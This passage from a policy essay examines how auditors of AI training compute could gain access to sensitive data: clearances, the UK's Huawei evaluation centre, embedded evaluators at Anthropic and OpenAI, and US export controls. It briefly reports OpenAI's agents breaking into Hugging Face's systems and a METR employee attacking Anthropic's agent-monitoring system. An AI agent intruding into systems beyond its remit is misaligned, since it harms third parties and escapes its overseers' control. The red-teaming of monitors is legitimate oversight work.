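The percentages follow the examples in *Mitigation Agreements*, guidance from DCSA, the clearance agency. They aren't fixed thresholds, because the outcome depends on the power that the shares give their holder.

The French group owns the whole firm, so only the last two rows apply. Under a special security agreement, the group could have one or two directors of its own alongside three outside directors and one or two cleared executives. However, Top Secret and compartmented information may require a further finding that giving the firm access serves the national interest. The intelligence agencies must agree to this finding when the material is theirs. A British or Canadian parent might avoid this step, because Congress exempted some firms from close allies in 2018.

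A proxy agreement puts no limit on what the firm can see, but it requires the parent to give up much more control. Three US citizens with no previous connection to either company would run the business independently. The French group would collect the profits and could approve or block only a few major decisions, such as a merger, a sale of the company's assets or a bankruptcy filing.

Either way, the firm needs a technology control plan to keep foreign staff and visitors away from material they aren't authorised to see, and a plan to separate its communications from the group's. It generally can't share an address with the group. These restrictions also mean that the specialists in Paris who would normally review an auditor's difficult calculation can't see it, so any second opinion has to come from cleared people in the United States.

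The review covers foreign owners thoroughly but mostly leaves out other conflicts of interest. A firm would not be considered under foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI) just because it earned 60% of its fees from the developer it is checking, or because an American rival of that developer owned part of it.

### No classified contract, no clearance

Suppose a commercial developer hires the same firm to check the 90-day run from the first section. The job logs and token counts are trade secrets. No agency needs the firm to see classified information, so nobody can sponsor it for a clearance. A developer that does classified work could sponsor the firm for that work, but not merely because its commercial records are valuable.

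The audit can still go ahead, because sharing trade secrets requires only the owner's permission. But no one with a government's access to criminal and intelligence records has checked the auditors' backgrounds, so the developer has to rely on its own checks and a contract.

An audit firm could get a sponsor for its clearance if a government agency hired it for work that requires classified information, such as comparing a developer's compute with a classified threshold. But it would be perverse to classify a threshold just to get the auditors vetted. An agency can also hire an individual expert as its own consultant and clear them under its own procedures, outside the contractor programme.

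Under a provision that FindLaw reproduces, the Department of Homeland Security can also clear some private-sector partners to receive classified information about cyber threats to critical infrastructure. Because the programme is for sharing the government's secrets, it isn't obvious that a firm that only reads another company's secrets would qualify.

A better model may be a law that requires vetting for access to sensitive but unclassified data, as the US nuclear industry already has. Details of a nuclear plant's security can count as Safeguards Information, which is unclassified. To see it, a person generally needs an FBI criminal history check, a finding that they are trustworthy, and a need to know. A similar law for AI could cover training configurations and checkpoints. Congress has also partly separated ownership reviews from clearances. Section 847 of the defence authorisation act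 for 2020 extends reviews of foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) to certain defence contractors that don't need clearances, if their contracts are above $5 million.

The third remedy is to second auditors to a public body, which would vet them and direct their work. The usual US scheme for lending outside staff to federal agencies covers universities and some non-profit organisations but not ordinary companies, so a commercial auditor would probably need a temporary government appointment. Secondment also creates a problem when it ends, because the auditor returns to a firm whose other clients may include the developer's competitors.

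An audit law could fill the gap if it specified who vets the auditor's staff, what foreign ownership would disqualify a firm, and how long its duty of confidentiality lasts. Those are the clauses to look for in the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in Congress and SB 315 in Illinois. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish information about them and take reports of misconduct. A public register would help a developer identify an auditor, but it would not replace a background check.

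### The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre

Britain has tried another arrangement. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for weaknesses in the Chinese company's telecoms equipment. Its staff were Huawei employees with British security clearances, and they examined the company's source code.

In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee questioned whether the centre could be independent while Huawei employed its staff, and recommended that they work for GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The National Security Adviser's review, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (UK Government, 2013), accepted that there appeared to be a conflict of interest, but concluded that employment by Huawei was the best way to guarantee full access to products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements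 with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for outsiders. The taxpayer might also become liable if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

The review instead gave the government more control. GCHQ, which could already veto recruits through vetting, would now also lead the selection of senior staff. An oversight board began work in 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later chaired it, with a Huawei executive as deputy chair. Its members came from government and the telecoms industry.

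This gave both sides some control over the staff. The state had investigated them and could keep them out, and Huawei had the ordinary protections of an employer. British security teams also judged the building secure enough, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all of the company's source code.

According to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021), the centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, against a budget for 40 with room for two more. Staff generally needed Developed Vetting, the top-secret level, which typically took six months, during which new recruits worked under escort. The requirement made hiring harder. In 2018 the centre turned away a significant number of potential recruits because of it, and removed one person who failed vetting after starting work.

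Huawei and the centre agreed its budget each year, so the board commissioned annual audits of its independence from Ernst & Young, whose team also held Developed Vetting clearances. The auditors examined finance, hiring, procurement, the planning of evaluations, Huawei's cooperation and the centre's reporting. For 2020 they found that the controls had worked, with four exceptions:

- Huawei had let the letter that delegated authority to the centre's director lapse on 20 December, and was late in issuing a new one.
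- Three staff did not yet have clearances, one of them after more than a year. The board said none of them had seen sensitive data.
- The centre had missed monthly meetings on its programme.
- Huawei had delivered six of nine hardware requests late.

These failings are fairly minor, but by agreement the audit did not cover the centre's technical competence, access to its building and computers, or whether the overall governance model was appropriate. It could show that the arrangement ran as designed, but not whether a company should pay for its own examination.

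The centre's findings are the best evidence of its independence. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), the centre completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and told British operators about several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. Many were basic errors with serious consequences, and some had survived from earlier versions of the same products. The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than Chinese state interference, had caused the defects.

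The centre had much more trouble establishing that it was looking at the right code. Engineers write source code, and a build process turns it into the binary, the version that machines run. Huawei's build process was so disorderly that the centre couldn't confirm that the source code in Banbury had produced the binaries in British networks. It tried to rebuild products and compare the results, but by early 2019 it had succeeded with only one, in a version that no British operator could deploy. The board could therefore offer only "limited assurance" that the long-term risks were manageable. Two years earlier, the HCSEC Oversight Board had concluded in *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) that the centre was meeting its obligations to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated.

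In 2020 Huawei provided eight builds that met the NCSC's test, and it promised to do the same for all officially released versions of carrier products sold in Britain from that December. It also fixed the vulnerabilities that the centre reported that year. The board still saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering.

Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report* presented the discovery of so many defects as a sign that the oversight model was working. The NCSC had said much the same. Both were right that the centre could find faults and was willing to report them. But Britain also wanted to know whether the equipment was safe to use, and the centre's findings on that were discouraging.

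A verifier checking training compute could face a similar problem. Even if the developer supplies complete and consistent job logs, the verifier still has to establish that they describe the run that produced the model. The centre had dozens of vetted specialists, a permanent office and the source code, yet it needed years to establish that kind of link for a handful of products. Better vetting would not have helped, because the obstacle was Huawei's build process.

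Decisions made elsewhere also disrupted the centre's work. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei's British company on its Entity List, which restricts exports, and this reduced the centre's productivity. On 1 November 2020 the centre moved to a new company, still indirectly owned by Huawei, because this was the only way to keep it running. After the United States tightened its rules again, the NCSC doubted that it could provide sufficient assurance for some products and advised operators to stop buying them. The board also complained that a contractual matter had limited the NCSC's freedom to choose what the centre examined. Publication stopped after the 2021 report, but City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that the work in Banbury was continuing.

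### Should public bodies carry out the most intrusive audits?

The parliamentary committee and the National Security Adviser argued about who should employ the people with the deepest access. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same question for advanced AI by comparing nine auditing regimes, mostly American, including those for aviation, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants.

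The paper finds that public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where risks are severe or poorly understood, checks are invasive, and information is sensitive, as in nuclear cybersecurity and aviation safety. Private auditors do most of the audits of radio devices and company accounts, which are more numerous and involve less potential harm. The paper groups tests that need access to a model's internal workings with nuclear power and aviation, and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in them. It suggests requiring security clearances for such tests of highly capable models. Private firms could handle governance audits, most security audits and simpler tests of a model's answers, under public supervision.

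The argument for using a public body instead of a private audit firm rests largely on independence. An auditor chosen by the developer it audits has a reason to be lenient, because it wants to be hired again. A public body doesn't need the developer's business, and it can have legal powers and cleared staff that a private firm lacks.

*Public vs Private Bodies* mentions audits of computing resources only as an emerging type and doesn't say who should do them. By its logic, that would depend on the method. Calculating compute from chip counts and job logs resembles ordinary auditing, while re-running part of the training is closer to the intrusive tests because it requires access to checkpoints, which are very sensitive.

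There are good reasons to resist the recommendation. Stein and colleagues describe how existing regimes divide the work, but acknowledge that they did not measure which work best. They assume that effective governance comes largely from matching the auditor to industry conditions. But regulators may have taken over nuclear audits for historical or political reasons, in which case the pattern is a weak guide to what AI needs. Some of the measures are also crude. For example, they estimate public concern about a risk by counting Google News results.

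The paper estimates that a public body in a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU could need hundreds of people for AI audits, and that examining a single threat might take up to a dozen. It concedes that public bodies are less flexible than private ones. A developer may also worry about giving its most valuable secrets to a government that has its own military and commercial interests in AI and could remove an inconvenient auditor by suspending a clearance.

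The Huawei centre somewhat weakens the independence argument, because its staff were on Huawei's payroll and still reported hundreds of embarrassing faults. However, the NCSC approved their programme, sponsored their clearances and chaired the board that oversaw them. Huawei also had a strong reason to cooperate because it wanted to keep selling in Britain. A private auditor that the developer chooses, pays and can dismiss would have none of that support.

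This suggests that who appoints and directs the auditors matters more than who employs them. *Public vs Private Bodies* is compatible with this, since it counts private specialists appointed by a public body as suitable for critical audits. For a compute check, an agency could choose the firm, vet its people and set their tasks, while the developer paid through a levy. That would still require enough qualified people. The 2013 review found that Britain had too few to fill the posts at the centre, GCHQ and the relevant government departments, and moving the centre's staff to GCHQ would not have added any.

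## Access by contract, without a clearance

A developer can show its trade secrets to anyone it trusts, so an auditor no government has vetted can read the job logs if the developer agrees. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside safety researchers work in their offices on this basis. These researchers, who have access similar to an employee's, are often called embedded evaluators. None of them came to check a compute claim, but their terms of access are the closest precedent for an auditor who does.

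### What an outsider agrees to

Access usually starts with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). The outsider promises to use what they learn only for the agreed purpose and to keep it secret, often for years after the work ends. The NDA also helps the developer in court, because a trade secret's owner must show they took reasonable steps to protect it, and an NDA counts as one. If the outsider breaks the agreement, the developer can sue. But a lawsuit can't undo the copying of a checkpoint, and a small nonprofit could never pay what the checkpoint was worth.

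Companies therefore tend to add the precautions they take with other contractors. A commercial background check covers identity, past jobs and criminal record, though it can't search intelligence files. An account in the outsider's own name shows the company which files they opened. A company laptop can block copying to other drives. The company also reads the outsider's report before publication.

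An AI company's power over an outside tester's report varies. In June 2026 Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through a remote interface. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR got better terms for a test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI's terms would seriously weaken a compute audit, because the audited company could block an unwelcome total without claiming that any number in the report was secret.

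Outsiders can read some of these terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company publishes the confidentiality and publication terms for its third-party testers. Several evaluators have also adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, under which they answer questions about their working conditions and conflicts of interest. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes one such disclosure, by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. OpenAI had agreed to give SecureBio five business days with a new model but gave it four. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

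Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

### Three weeks at Anthropic, six days at OpenAI

According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that were new to the company. Anthropic had previously given employee-level access to an individual researcher, Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025).

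Greenblatt was also one of three people who visited OpenAI in July and August 2026, after the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The other two came from METR. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

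They had records of the agents' behaviour but could not query the model involved. Charnock and colleagues note that they also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. There was far more material than three people could read, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. Greenblatt later wrote that the results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

A compute check would run into both problems. The hardware calculation starts from infrastructure data, so a verifier without that data would have to take the chip count on trust. There would also be more data to review. Three people working eight-hour days for six days have 144 hours in total. With 876 million chip-hours a year at the example site, each hour of the team's time would have to cover about six million. The team would have to sample the logs or automate the search, and any automation would also need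 to be checked.

### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September executives from both companies and from Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices, NPR reported. The pledge is voluntary, and a signatory could keep it without letting anyone count its AI chips. The evaluators who spoke to NPR said that no standards govern how they work with the companies.

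Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic says the evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic and Accenture have also had a commercial partnership since December 2025, including a joint group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other businesses. An evaluator who found that Anthropic had understated its compute would embarrass a company that is both a client and a sales partner. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the laboratories they assess.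 NPR reported that the companies' press releases did not address the conflict.

A large consultancy has advantages, since it can staff a long assignment and survive the loss of one client. Nonprofits also depend on AI companies to some extent. METR says it takes no payment from them, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Even so, Anthropic could have avoided the problem of the commercial partnership by choosing another firm. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding, which would at least remove the fee.

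### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the safety or inner workings of AI models. According to the company's statement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they may receive model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and may talk with staff, depending on the evaluation. The details differ a good deal between assessors, and the blogger thezvi collected them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

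| Assessor | Task | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant code and training data, monitoring systems | Agreed claims, models and periods only |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts at tasks | Samples of checkpoints, recorded attempts and monitoring records | One run |
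| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests, their results and safety documents | Six weeks, and no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most informative. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because the information is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six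 Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. The same rule applies to redactions in Apollo's two public reports, and Apollo can say how the redactions affect its conclusions.

These rules would suit a compute audit fairly well. A verifier could report that a developer's declared total was accurate to within 30% and leave out the supporting evidence, such as the chip count, the utilisation and the number of parameters.

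The rule on conversations would cause more trouble. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that the training run had also used a second cluster, a verifier under this rule would have to find the cluster in the records or ask the company to confirm it. If the company refused, the verifier could report the refusal and its effect on the conclusions, but not the engineer's remark.

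Critics say these arrangements fall well short of what Altman promised. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list.

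A verifier checking a declared run could do without Slack, because neither calculation depends on office conversation. A verifier looking for an undeclared run may need it, because the developer won't have put that run on the list of agreed topics and a chance remark may be the first sign of it. Charnock and colleagues recommend a better default, under which evaluators get any further information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing.

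### Background checks and nationality

Press accounts of the two schemes mention no background check or nationality condition, but the contracts may well contain both. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI approves individual members of the assessors' teams in many cases, which lets it veto people whatever its reasons. Its protocols also provide for a secure on-site environment, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods usually delay moves between employers, which a clearance does not prevent.

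Charnock and colleagues list several ways to reduce the risk to intellectual property, including vetting personnel, supervising evaluators, keeping them away from unrelated operations and limiting what they can take off site. Most of these precautions work even if the company knows little about an evaluator's background.

Nationality will probably become an issue before long. Accenture has its headquarters in Dublin and Faculty started in London, so some of the people on the Anthropic assignment may be foreign persons under US export law, and they could need more than Anthropic's permission for access.

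### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The cases involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. The Wall Street Journal named the three as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. It also reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety group helping to analyse OpenAI's models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* noted that nobody had publicly identified the group or the material.

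All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, according to thezvi. Balesni later wrote that in the week he left, he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's public promise, and he says nobody had a good answer. In a report carried by KBC as *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling 'sensitive information'*, the BBC said it understood that the company had dismissed the three for alleged mishandling of sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

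Outsiders can't judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. They may have ignored a clear rule. Or the rule may have been written for ordinary leaks and fitted badly once the company had invited assessors in and its chief executive had promised them almost as much access as an employee has. An employee who took that promise literally and acted on it could have got into trouble.

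The US Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. A conversation with a private assessor about a safety concern doesn't clearly qualify for this protection.

A compute check would put employees in the same position quite often. A verifier might notice a drop in utilisation on day 40 and ask an engineer about it. She knows her team tried a new optimizer, which failed. The true answer would help confirm the developer's figure, but it would also reveal an unpublished experiment to an outsider. If no written terms cover the question, an engineer who answers may lose her job, so a cautious one will say nothing.

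Under OpenAI's November terms, if an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. This clear rule protects an honest employee from guessing wrongly. But the three dismissed researchers object that the new arrangements make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, and they have a point, since the employee with the most awkward information may be the least willing to talk with the company involved. For a compute check, a developer could set the limits by subject instead of by person. Any employee could then answer questions about chips, job times, active parameters and token counts, and would refer everything else to a named official, who would have to answer within a few days and record the reason for any refusal.

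### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4, for how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, the best existing practice as of January 2026, as the starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company.

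At AAL-4, auditors can rule out deception on any point that matters to their conclusions. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons. The proposal's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, who stand to gain work if developers adopt it. That interest gives little reason to doubt their admission that the most ambitious audits are not yet feasible.

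The scale predates these arrangements, so placing them on it takes judgement. METR's remote test of GPT-5.6 Sol looks like AAL-1. The November agreements come closer to AAL-2 in the material assessors can access, but they fall short of it as a view of the whole company because each covers a narrow question and OpenAI decides much of what the assessors see. Accenture's assignment could reach AAL-2 if its access turns out to be as broad as Anthropic says.

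A compute claim can need any of these levels, depending on how much the verifier distrusts the developer. AAL-1 might be enough to catch an arithmetical mistake in an honest declaration. The developer in the first section, which hid a third of its compute by giving false figures for both utilisation and tokens, could pass a check that relied on its own records, so ruling out a lie like that requires AAL-4.

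### What these assessors could tell about compute

None of these assessments was a compute audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* does include compute allocation, meaning how a company divides its computing power among its projects, in the information that auditors should be able to see. Charnock and colleagues suggest that embedded assessors might one day check whether developers were keeping to limits on the pace of development. But the published terms of OpenAI's agreements cover the six items unevenly:

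| Item | What OpenAI's assessors get | What a compute check would need |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster layout and chip inventory | Nothing announced | Number and type of chips, and which could work together |
| Power and job logs | Nothing announced, since the monitoring records concern models' behaviour | Dates, chips per job and evidence of utilisation |
| Training configuration | Source code and documents on agreed topics | Number of active parameters |
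| Dataset size and token counts | Selected training data | Total tokens processed at every stage |
| Checkpoints and optimizer states | Samples of checkpoints or the ability to query them | Copies of both, but only to re-run part of the training |
| Final weights | Use of selected models, and analysis of their internals by Goodfire | Nothing |

The assessors get some access to the most sensitive items and apparently none to the two least sensitive, which a compute check needs first. This makes sense, because someone studying whether a model deceives people has to work with the model and doesn't need a list of chips. It also suggests that secrecy is not the main obstacle to a compute check by contract, since a company that lets outsiders query its unreleased models could presumably let them count its hardware.

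Even METR, which is examining a whole training run, may not be able to work out its size. A sample could show that the model's recorded attempts at tasks average 30,000 tokens each. For a model with 10¹¹ active parameters, generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six more:

compute = 8 × 10¹¹ × 30,000 × number of attempts

The run would have taken 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with 100 million attempts and 7.2 × 10²⁴ with 300 million, but a random sample of them would look the same in both cases. METR would need the total number of attempts, a single figure in the developer's records that reveals much less than a checkpoint does.

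"Employee-like access" wouldn't necessarily give a verifier the access they need, because employees at a large company don't all see the same things. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments or as senior alignment researchers. A contract for a compute check should instead specify the access of the engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster.

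## Export controls on showing technical data to foreign nationals

Under American export law, a company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's own country. This is called a deemed export. Showing such material to a foreign auditor may therefore require a licence as well as the developer's permission.

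The rules are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They cover commercial goods, software and knowledge, including many with military uses. For each item and each verifier, a developer has to answer four questions:

1. Is the item technology or source code that the regulations cover?
2. Do the regulations restrict it for the verifier's country?
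3. Would the verifier's access count as a release?
4. Is the verifier a foreign person, and of which country?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the verifier usually doesn't need a licence. Mistakes can lead to heavy fines, and people who wilfully break the rules face up to 20 years in prison, so companies tend to be cautious.

### Technology, source code and plain facts

Under BIS's *Part 734*, the regulations cover almost every item in the United States, though not every covered item needs a licence. They cover information only if it counts as technology, which BIS's *Part 772* defines as information necessary for developing, producing, using, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing an item. Technology can take any form, including a spoken remark or something a visitor notices in a room.

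Many of the figures needed for a compute check probably fall outside this definition. Nobody needs the number of chips in a data centre, the dates of a training run or the number of tokens to make or run a chip. A detailed wiring plan probably falls within the definition, because an engineer could use it to build a similar cluster. The regulations also cover the training source code, since it is software.

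Published material is exempt from these controls. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, material counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Weights that a developer posts online for anyone to copy should qualify, as should a token count in a public technical report. Files that an auditor reads under a non-disclosure agreement do not qualify.

University researchers often rely on another exemption, for fundamental research. This is research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, and for which the researchers have accepted no proprietary or national security restrictions. The exemption would give an academic verifier only limited help. It covers the results of the research but not controlled technology that a company supplies for it, so a developer's source code stays under the regulations even if a professor is reading it.

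The professor's own results, such as a better method for estimating utilisation, could still qualify for the exemption. A developer that sponsors the work may check the draft for secrets it supplied without affecting the exemption. A broader right to block publication, like the one OpenAI had over METR's post about GPT-5.6 Sol, would probably disqualify the results.

### Chip designs and cluster operations

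BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, in which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E001, for example, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Each entry gives the reasons for control, and a separate chart shows which countries those reasons apply to. An employer may therefore need a licence to show a drawing to a Chinese engineer but not to a Canadian one. Items that are covered by the regulations but not on the list are called EAR99. Sharing EAR99 technology with a foreign colleague seldom needs a licence, unless the government has restricted that person or the purpose.

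Even for a controlled chip, the regulations generally restrict only the technology "required" for it, meaning the part peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product controlled at 400 MHz or above. If methods A, B and C can produce a 399 MHz version, and the product reaches 400 MHz only when D and E are added, then only D and E are required. By the same logic, sharing the design work that lifts an AI chip above a performance limit may need a licence even when sharing instructions for mounting the chip in a rack does not.

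Knowing how to run a cluster is even further from what these controls usually target. Some entries cover technology for the "use" of an item, which BIS defines as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. BIS has long read this definition as requiring all six together, except where an entry names one of them separately. A job log might show that the scheduler moved a task away from failed chips, which is information about operation but not about overhaul. A licence exception in eCFR's *§ 740.13 Technology and software—unrestricted (TSU)* also covers operation technology, roughly what a lawful buyer needs to run its equipment.

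When Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, it left deemed exports out of the new licence requirement, though older controls on chip technology still covered them. A foreign verifier should therefore be able to learn much about how a developer ran its cluster. This is harder when the developer designs its own chips, because an engineer explaining a drop in utilisation may start to explain how the chip works.

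### What counts as a release

BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection by a foreign person that reveals technology or source code, or a spoken or written exchange of it with them. Merely being in the same building as the technology is therefore not a release. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a US national laboratory's guidance for its staff, gives reading specifications or plans as an example of one.

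Data-centre visits are easier than they once were because the rule now covers inspection that "reveals" technology. The 2014 edition, published by GovInfo (2014), counted a foreigner's visual inspection of American equipment and facilities as a release in itself. BIS replaced that version in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), explaining that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. A foreign verifier can probably walk between the racks and count the equipment, but it could be a release if an engineer opens a server and explains how the company designed the board.

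If a Canadian auditor's login lets her open a folder of chip designs but she never does, then on BIS's explanation the developer hasn't released anything to her. The developer would still want a record of which files she opened to prove this, and blocking the folder would be safer. Giving her a password so that she can read the designs needs the same authorisation as giving her the designs.

Sending a file to another country is normally an export, whoever reads it there. Torres Trade Law's *End-to-End Encryption and a New Understanding of Technology and Software Export Controls* describes an exception for unclassified data that is encrypted to a set standard all the way from sender to recipient and isn't deliberately stored in Russia or certain other countries, including China. A developer could therefore keep encrypted backups of its chip designs in Ireland without exporting them. But when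 a foreign auditor decrypts a file and reads it, the developer has released whatever technology the file contains.

### Which nationality counts

An engineer on a temporary work visa counts as a foreign person, no matter how long they have lived in the United States. Foreign companies, foreign governments and international organisations also count as foreign persons.

This gives a very different result from vetting. The CAISI engineer's parents in China could delay or prevent her clearance, but they make no difference under export law because she is a US citizen. A Canadian colleague with no worrying ties is a foreign person under the same law. The export rules don't require an audit firm to assign only citizens to a job, and a firm that turned away permanent residents or protected people, such as refugees, could break a US law against discrimination in hiring. The export rules take their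 list of protected people from that law.

BIS's *Deemed exports* says that a person with more than one foreign nationality is normally treated as a national of the country of their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese-born engineer who later became an Australian citizen therefore counts as Australian. If his status is unclear, perhaps because of links to a restricted organisation, BIS can look at his family, professional, financial and employment ties.

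The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and their technical data, are stricter. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that under ITAR, a release to a foreign national counts as an export to every country where that person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residence. The same engineer would count as both Australian and Chinese. These rules would matter mainly if a developer trained a model for a weapons system, because commercial models aren't normally on the US Munitions List.

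Export restrictions also apply after technology leaves the United States. If a developer in San Francisco sends controlled designs to an audit firm's London office, it exports them to Britain. An American auditor who flies to London with the designs on her laptop also exports them. If someone in the London office then shows them to an Indian colleague, American law treats this as a further export to India, though the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, allows some exceptions.

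### The six items

The table shows how the test applies to material the developer has not published, assuming that neither the verifier nor the audit firm is on a restricted list and that Commerce has not sent the developer special instructions.

| Item | Status under the EAR | Showing it to a foreign verifier in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster layout and chip inventory | Counts and serial numbers are probably not technology, but detailed chip, board or network designs may be | Normally no licence for the inventory and an outline; detailed designs depend on the entry and the country |
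| Power and job logs | Mostly facts about operation | Normally no licence |
| Training configuration | Often technology or source code, but usually EAR99 | Normally no licence, if the developer removes anything that reveals a controlled chip's design |
| Dataset size and token counts | Probably not technology | Normally no licence |
| Checkpoints and optimizer states | Probably technology | Normally no licence at present, but Commerce can require one at short notice |
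| Final weights | Probably technology, and exempt if published | Same as for checkpoints |

These judgements are not official rulings, and a developer that is unsure can ask BIS to classify an item or give an advisory opinion. The result is fairly encouraging for a compute check, because most of the numbers that both calculations need are in the easy rows. Trade secrecy is still a reason to withhold them, but a developer that cites export law when refusing to give a foreign auditor a chip count should have to identify the rule.

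### Licences and technology control plans

If the answer to all four questions is yes, the developer applies to BIS for a licence, describing the verifier, the technology and how it will stop the verifier from seeing anything else. Other departments, including Defense, State and Energy, can review the application. A 1995 executive order gives the government 90 days to decide a case or refer it to the president, though the 90-day period can pause while officials wait for more information. The decision could therefore take as long as the example run.

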